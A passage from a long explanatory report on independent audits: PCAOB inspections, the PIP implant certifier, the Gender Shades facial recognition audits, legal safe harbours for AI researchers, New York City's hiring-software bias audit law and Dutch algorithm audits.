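George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the Big Four's audits improved as much as their inspection results did. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and that a fall as large as the actual one would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. Something must have changed, but it could be the audits, the choice of audits to inspect, or the regulator's willingness to find fault.

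Kramer suspects that some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB or the SEC to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. In the previous year, all four firms' reports carried the same date. This time two were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The new chair of the PCAOB and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, which had the steepest fall in findings, and neither body has said whether they recused themselves. EY credits the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

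Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with separate measurements. The closest equivalent for company accounts is the number of companies that later have to correct them, and corrections can take years to appear.

The PCAOB is also weaker than it was. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, which CFO Dive reports was 9.4 per cent less than the year before. According to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026), the board has since approved a further cut, which still needs the SEC's consent. In August 2026 the board planned to close its Office of the Investor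 Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Law360).

Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the watchdog's inspectors still found faults in 66 per cent of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025. But a body that checks auditors can lose its independence too. If it then reports fewer faults, outsiders may mistake the drop for an improvement in auditing.

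### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Between 300,000 and 400,000 women worldwide received its implants. To sell them under EU law, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state authorises to check whether products meet legal requirements. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company.

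TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records, which might have shown how little medical-grade gel PIP was buying, and never had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that he had told staff to hide the evidence from the inspectors. The fraud came to light in 2010, when the French health regulator inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court sent Mas to prison. PIP was bankrupt, so many of the women with its implants sued TÜV Rheinland.

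The courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had to pay. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, asked for €40,000, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2017 the court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if it has evidence that a product may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to find out whether it does. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2020, however, it ruled in a health insurer's case that a notified body that neglects its duties can in principle be liable to patients. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris court of appeal found the company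 negligent in 2021.

A certifier that inspects only what the manufacturer chooses to show it will rarely find evidence that would oblige it to look harder. The EU now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The threat of liability probably did little to make TÜV Rheinland more careful at the time, because the courts took more than ten years to clarify that liability.

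### Audit designs in other industries

Stein and colleagues compared who does the auditing in nine industries. *Outsider Oversight* looks at how audits work in a wider range of fields, including nursing homes, organic food and children's toys. It compares how each scheme picks its targets, keeps auditors independent, gives them access, sets standards for their work and follows up on the results.

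Nearly all the schemes have specific standards, and all of them give auditors some way to see confidential information. Wherever the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor needs accreditation. Fewer than half the schemes make auditors rotate, and the evidence for rotation is mixed. Familiarity seems to make auditors more lenient. In a study of almost 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were easier on factories they had visited before. But an auditor who leaves after a year takes with them what they have learned about the client.

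The evidence for surprise visits is stronger, at least where the auditee can tidy up in advance. Patients rated 205 English hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods. Research on nursing homes found that unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care, though announced ones may be better for finding organisational problems, perhaps because the right people are there to answer questions.

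Some schemes use complaints to decide whom to audit. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at their next inspection. But a regulator that follows complaints may neglect people who complain less. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets.

*Outsider Oversight* concludes that a turn towards "audits alone is unlikely to achieve actual algorithmic accountability". It says an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and has to do little afterwards. It recommends a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, legal access for outside investigators, and an oversight board for AI auditors modelled on the PCAOB. The conclusion about audits alone seems right, and it is supported by the evidence from Gujarat, where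 the new auditors told the truth about plants slightly over the limit but those plants mostly did nothing in response.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Accountants have spent decades agreeing on what counts as revenue, a debt or a loss. They still disagree, and poor checking of companies' estimates was among the most common failings the PCAOB found at BDO and Grant Thornton. But an inspector can compare an auditor's files with a detailed written standard. Nobody has settled how often a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, or which of several incompatible definitions of fairness a hiring program should meet. An AI auditor can therefore choose the definition that favors a client and please the client without writing anything false. A regulator like the PCAOB for AI auditors would have to write much of its standard before it could inspect anyone.

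The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked because a college could go to the same outlet ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same kind of equipment. AI is easier to check in one respect, because a second team can put the same questions to the same model if the developer keeps a copy of the tested version. This would expose an auditor who had invented the results, but not one who had asked easy questions. If the second team wrote its own questions and found more failures, the first could reply that it had been testing for something else. Paying auditors for accuracy is difficult without an agreed right answer.

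Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing the same standard job. Far fewer teams can examine a frontier model, and each would need time to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields for that reason. A common fund would be easier to copy because it doesn't need a settled standard or repeatable measurements. But the Gujarat trial never tested a fund by itself, and a developer that chooses its own auditor can still pick a lenient one even if the fund pays.

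## Facial recognition audits done without the companies' permission

Auditors whom nobody has hired don't have to worry about losing a client. Joy Buolamwini was a master's student at MIT when she began the best-known audit of this kind, after face detection software had trouble with her own face. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that classify people in photographs as male or female. They chose the products, set the criteria and decided what to publish without giving the companies a say.

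### Testing faces that other tests left out

The photo collections then used to test such products contained mostly light-skinned faces. In one released by the US government, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women, so a product could have got every one of them wrong and still scored over 95 per cent.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments had unusually high shares of women, their members' skin ranged from very dark to very light, and the portraits were public. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, with a six-point scale that doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent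 of the new collection.

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells Face++. The companies offered them for app developers to build into their own apps, and the researchers tested them with the same black-box access these developers had. Like an audit of a model's developer, such a test can cover many apps at once but can't show how any of them uses the results.

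These were the error rates in the spring of 2017:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of a third is very bad for a commercial product. This high error rate is hard to see from the overall figures in the last column.

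The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were the most consistent and included many people from both skin groups. Among these portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified 24 per cent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

### What the companies did next

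The researchers sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii a version of the paper without company names on 19 December 2017, and published the names in February 2018. Computer security researchers similarly warn a product's maker about a flaw and wait before publishing it. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after the warning, while Microsoft and Megvii took about six months to release theirs.

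Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same faces. They added products from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face recognition company, neither of which the first audit had covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
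| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies' products improved most for the group with the worst results in the audit. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is probably the best evidence that the publicity mattered.

The comparison still doesn't prove that the first audit caused the improvements. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much their products had improved by 2018. The researchers had also picked the first three companies partly for their market share, not at random, and five companies are too few to even out the differences between them.

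Face recognition was already improving. Its errors have roughly halved every two years for decades, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists. If gender classification had kept the same pace, error rates would have dropped by about a third between the two tests. IBM's rate for darker-skinned women halved, and the other two companies' rates fell by around nine-tenths. The general trend could therefore account for a good part of IBM's improvement, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the other two.

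The companies might have tuned their products to this particular test. They never received the photographs, but the paper explained how to build a similar set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini measured, but IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. The follow-up also had a weakness, because it left out any face that a product failed to detect.

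To fix the fault, IBM collected a more varied set of faces from the photo site Flickr. The people in the pictures had not agreed to their use in facial recognition, a problem the audit's criteria did not cover.

### Amazon's objections and the pause on police sales

Amazon disputed the result in January 2019, saying that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, and that the researchers had not used the current version of its product, Rekognition. It was already in a similar argument with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with police mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon said that the ACLU had accepted any match with a confidence score of at least 80 per cent, while Rekognition's documentation recommended 99 per cent for police work. The ACLU pointed out that 80 per cent was the default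 setting.

Both sides had valid arguments, but nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closest in December 2019 with a study of 189 face recognition algorithms. Most performed differently across demographic groups. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. This answered Amazon's general argument that gender classification results are weak evidence about face recognition. It didn't settle the dispute over Rekognition itself, because NIST tests only what companies submit and Amazon had not submitted its product.

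Amazon kept selling face recognition to the police until June 2020. That month, amid protests across the United States over the murder of George Floyd, it announced a one-year pause on police use, which it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police departments until there was a federal law, and IBM left the business altogether. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* in letters to Amazon and federal agencies for two years. The audits gave them evidence, but the companies seem to have given up the sales only because of the protests.

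Several states and cities restricted facial recognition, and San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville banned their own agencies from using it. Bills introduced in Congress in 2019 and 2020 failed. Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer shares the original portraits because EU privacy law now protects many of them, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

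Police kept using face recognition. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a tenth of US police departments use it and that Clearview, which neither audit covered, is one of the most common suppliers. By March 2026 there had been at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people. Better software would not have prevented all of them. For example, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

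### How accurate face recognition is now

NIST has in effect become a permanent auditor of face recognition. Developers voluntarily submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs that the developers never see, which makes it hard to tune a product to the test. It publishes the results under the developers' names. NIST currently tests algorithms that estimate age from faces but not ones that estimate sex, so there is no official update to the *Gender Shades* figures. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors in age estimation and the gaps between groups are both shrinking in the newest algorithms.

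Facial recognition has become very accurate on good photographs. Comparing two mugshots at a threshold that allows one false match in a million, the best system in March 2026 missed about one true match in 500. Systems still make more errors on poorer pictures. One leading system missed about one match in 30 when it searched a collection of visa photos for a face from a kiosk camera.

False matches remain much more common for some groups, even with good photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists a shortage of training images of a group as one possible cause. The Federation of American Scientists found that, on average, the ten most accurate systems in NIST's March 2025 figures produced false matches about 23 times as often for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as often for women as for men. The top system falsely matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over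 65, compared with about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

Ratios for such narrow groups are unreliable, and a photo filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the company sees only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups in practice. Still, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST scientist, reports "broad durable gains" but lists demographics among the remaining caveats. Errors have become rarer for everyone but are still unequal, and the inequality matters more to someone whose face the police are comparing with millions of others than to someone unlocking a phone.

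### Which audits have consequences

Few audits have had as much effect as *Gender Shades*. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022, and also examined audits by journalists, campaigners, government bodies, law firms, consultants and companies. They call consequences such as a recall, a redesign or a new rule "fairly uncommon", but give no percentage. For most academic audits, they couldn't tell whether any consequences had followed. Only 14 per cent of the abstracts of academic product audits contained the word "accountability".

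Journalists had the strongest record. Their audits led to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using a tool for targeting housing adverts, and to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich patients in cities. Legal action was also effective. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, helped to stop an algorithm that graded school-leaving exams and another that sorted visa applications. In Idaho, the ACLU won a court order against an algorithm's cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities.

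In the audits that worked, the auditors usually named a particular company or agency and asked it for something specific. They put effort into publicity and often worked with the people the system had harmed. Birhane and colleagues think these practices matter more than who the auditor is or whether the audit happens before or after release. *Gender Shades* named several competitors at once, which gave each company a reason not to be the last to respond.

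This comparison probably makes journalists and campaigners look better than they are. Birhane and colleagues took a broad sample of academic papers, but for journalism they looked at two of the most prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup. Newsrooms become prominent partly because their stories have consequences. The advice to be specific also has a drawback, because a company can fix what the audit measured and leave everything else alone.

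### Legal risks and safe harbours

*Gender Shades* needed only the access that any developer had. Other audits may require fake accounts or automated data collection, which many websites forbid. With a chatbot, the questions themselves may break the rules, because an auditor who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a poison has to ask it.

Breaking a website's terms of service can be a breach of contract, so the company may close the auditor's account or sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, but the threat of prosecution has receded. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are allowed to see information do not break the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.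 Companies can still sue for breach of contract, however, and a test for unfair error rates may not count as security research.

In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deborah Raji, who led the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, says that some companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits against outside auditors, though the article names no cases. Companies can also close an auditor's account, which is much easier than suing. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its image generator would produce near-copies of film stills.

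*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action or suspend accounts over good-faith safety research. More than a hundred researchers supported the idea in an open letter. Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these inadequate because the companies decide who gets in.

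The main difficulty for companies is that a researcher and a criminal can type the same request. If a company has to let suspicious users continue in case they are researchers, some of those users will do harm. One answer in the proposal is for a university or another independent body to vouch for researchers in advance. This seems workable for academics, but less so for someone like Southen, who found a fault without belonging to any institution.

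A second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes ways to handle flaws after someone finds them. It calls for a standard reporting form, so that a company can reproduce the problem, and for a programme at each company that accepts reports about more than security. It also calls for a shared system that passes a report on to everyone it affects, because a trick that gets round one model's safety training often works on other companies' models. If the finder tells only one developer before publishing, the others get no time to prepare.

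A safe harbour gives auditors permission but no extra access. Raji's proposal in the Stanford HAI article would go further by having the Federal Trade Commission use its legal powers to obtain data from companies and share it with certified auditors.

Companies and governments have adopted parts of these ideas. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, includes a promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. In 2024, however, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for people who bypass the protections on AI models to test them for bias and other harms, partly because the obstacles researchers described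 came from companies' terms of service and not from copyright law.

EU law gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. But American protections for auditors of AI products depend largely on policies that a company or the Justice Department can withdraw.

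## New York City's required audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires companies to hire an auditor to check for bias in software that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). After two delays, the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023.

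### Who has to do what

The law applies to tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight therefore seems to have no duties under the law.

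The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in a question-and-answer document, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers filling jobs based at a New York office may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on their website, including the number of applicants, the selection rates and the source of the data. They must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, though a general notice on the jobs page is enough. Fines range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023). Fines can accrue daily, and Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year.

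The employer chooses and pays the auditor, much as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. The auditor can't be anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor, has a financial interest in either, or helped to build or use the tool. But auditors need no licence or approval from the city. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Vendors usually have the model and the data, but the law puts no duties on them.

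### The impact ratio

The city does specify a minimum set of calculations. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 white applicants and 63 of 300 Black applicants for an interview. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 21 per cent, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two.

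US federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool in the example would fail it. The rule isn't a legal definition of discrimination, and it doesn't account for sample size. If the tool had selected 12 of 40 white applicants and 6 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With the larger numbers in the example, chance would produce a gap that big less than once in a hundred times.

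Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark, at four-fifths or any other ratio. Under this law, an employer whose tool gets a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool once it has posted that ratio. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws, but DCWP doesn't enforce those and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers use the median as their cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the result a lot. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 540 of the men and 460 of the women score above the median. The ratio for women is 0.85, which looks fine. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and these are 60 men and 40 women, the ratio falls to 0.67. A small difference in average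 scores is enough to produce numbers like these.

### What the ratio leaves out

The law doesn't require audits to test whether a tool is valid, meaning whether it measures anything relevant to the job. A tool that picked people at random would get ratios close to 1 and be useless. The required calculations also would not have revealed the failure described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, in which a reporter answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English.

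Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to check for discrimination by age or disability. Consumer Reports gives the example of a tutoring company that settled a case with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The EEOC had accused the company of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is meant to avoid unreliable figures, but the cutoff is based on a group's share of the data, not its size. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is plenty to detect a gap such as 30 versus 21 per cent. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing from published reports for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

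There can be a real difference even when the ratio is above 0.8. The hiring program described earlier, which wrongly rejected 12 per cent of qualified women and 10 per cent of qualified men, would have a ratio of 0.98 among qualified applicants.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Finding and processing them took hundreds of hours. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

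In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. City rules forbid auditors to guess, so they leave these applicants out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much including them could change the results. Suppose another 100 people in the example above had not stated their race. If all of them were Black and the tool had rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 63 out of 400, and the ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.53. If the tool had selected all of them, the ratio would rise to 1.36. Under such extreme assumptions, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing people have the same racial mix as everyone else, 28 per cent could be, which is still a lot of uncertainty.

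About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16 per cent used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no standards for test data. Some auditors filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, which makes the results worthless as evidence about the tools.

Employers that use the same tool may pool their real records for an audit, and a new customer can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found many identical figures in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue's tools, and thought they probably came from the same analyses. Sharing an audit saves work, and many small employers probably couldn't gather enough data alone. But employers set different cut-offs and hire for different jobs, so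 a pooled result is weak evidence about any one employer.

The calculations are easy to scale up. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to do these calculations. Many of the difficulties they list concern the input data.

### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

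In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits from 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

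The students found no posted audit for about 95 per cent of these employers, but this doesn't show that all of them were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such software, or may have decided that its software doesn't "substantially" assist anyone. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it is keeping secret, or one on a page that the students never found. It may also have emailed its notice instead of posting it. Some of these cases are violations and some aren't, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

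Two employers using identical software could have different duties if one claims to give the score less weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which may be the clearest effect of the law that the study found.

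Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial reason to say that the market needs them, but their account fits the numbers. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

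Hiding a bad result can be cheaper for an employer than posting it. A posted ratio of 0.6 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a case, and losing that case might cost far more than a city fine. The risk of a federal case has fallen since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on statistical disparities, but private lawsuits remain possible.

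Some employers publish unfavourable results. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues put together, 53 per cent of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is closer to the Cornell study's than it looks, because the reports in that study had about 30 ratios each, and a few low ratios spread across many reports can leave a large share of them with at least one.

Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. The two ideas would work best together, since an employer that decides it is exempt would not register.

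### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement during the law's first two years "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few, perhaps partly because complaints didn't reach the agency. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, posing as people with a complaint about hiring software, and 311 misrouted three-quarters of their calls. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

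Even if the phone line had worked perfectly, it might not have brought in many complaints. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but applicants who received no notice may not know that a tool was used.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had posted the results. DCWP had largely ignored its own investigation procedures. It had also seldom asked the city's technology office for help, although it admitted having little expertise of its own. Timko and Schmidt describe the Comptroller's review in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and so would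 gain from stricter enforcement.

The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, and all had published an audit. The review therefore left out employers that had not published one. An agency that inspects only companies that publish audits gives other companies a reason not to publish.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more use of the technology office and closer reviews of posted audits. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. It cited a lack of resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because an agency that receives almost no complaints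 and rarely looks for violations would lack such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. Like the audit offices described earlier, the Comptroller could expose the failure but not correct it.

### New leadership in 2026

DCWP has since become a stronger agency. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Lack of resources is therefore a less convincing excuse than it was in 2025. DCWP's commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. He said in a speech, summarised in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), that the city would regulate AI largely by enforcing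 existing laws.

But hiring audits may not be a high priority for the agency. WilmerHale gives more prominence to personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In August 2026 the agency's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

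Other places have been slow to copy the audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) compares New York's law with two newer ones. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to tell employees about their use of AI, but the detailed rules on notices are on hold. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but replaces the bias audit with more detailed disclosure. Courts there may consider evidence of bias testing, so an employer might still pay for an audit as a defence.

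### What an applicant can do with an audit

Local Law 144 relies on applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with biased software. But the Cornell students, who had training, often failed to find the audits within half an hour, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Most were tables of rates and ratios that did not note that a lower ratio means a larger disadvantage.

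Even an applicant who finds the report and sees a ratio of 0.74 for her group doesn't know which cut-off the employer uses or whether the data includes the employer's own applicants. She also can't tell whether a human recruiter would treat her better, because nobody has to publish a ratio for recruiters. The employer must explain in its notice how to ask for an accommodation, for example because of a disability, but doesn't otherwise have to offer her another way to apply, so if she needs the job, she will probably apply anyway.

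The law also doesn't let a rejected applicant sue an employer for failing to commission or post an audit. She can report the employer to DCWP, or bring a discrimination claim under other laws and use the posted ratio as one piece of evidence, though it would not be strong evidence about her own rejection.

Derek Mobley had no audit to rely on when he sued Workday, a maker of hiring software, in a federal court in California in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. The judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, and in 2025 let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These rulings did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns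 a vendor and age discrimination, neither of which New York's audit law covers. A court can also order a company to hand over records that job applicants could not get from its website.

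## Dutch welfare algorithms, state auditors and affected people

When New York's State Comptroller reviewed the hiring law, it examined the agency that enforces the law, not the hiring software. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines the government's algorithms and reports to parliament. In Amsterdam, a council of people on benefits and their advocates also questioned a fraud detection model before the city used it on anyone. New York's hiring audits include neither a state auditor who examines the software nor affected people who can question it.

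Dutch interest in such checks owes a lot to a scandal over childcare benefits. From 2013 to 2020, the national benefits office used a model to choose which applications its staff should review by hand. The model took nationality into account, which the data protection authority later called discriminatory. According to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

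### Nine algorithms and a public auditor

The government had no basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Court of Audit wrote some, consulting government organisations and drawing on existing laws and standards. It published them as a framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and ethical questions are part of all four areas. Its questions include whether anyone checks for bias, who can change the code, and what the contract with an outside supplier says.

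In *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the Court then applied the framework to nine algorithms in use. For each risk, the organisation had to explain its precautions and supply documents to prove them. At least two auditors judged whether the precautions worked and how much risk remained. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any of the most important points.

| What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
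|---|---|---|
| Helps judge whether drivers are medically fit | Passed | |
| Matches traffic fines to addresses | Passed | |
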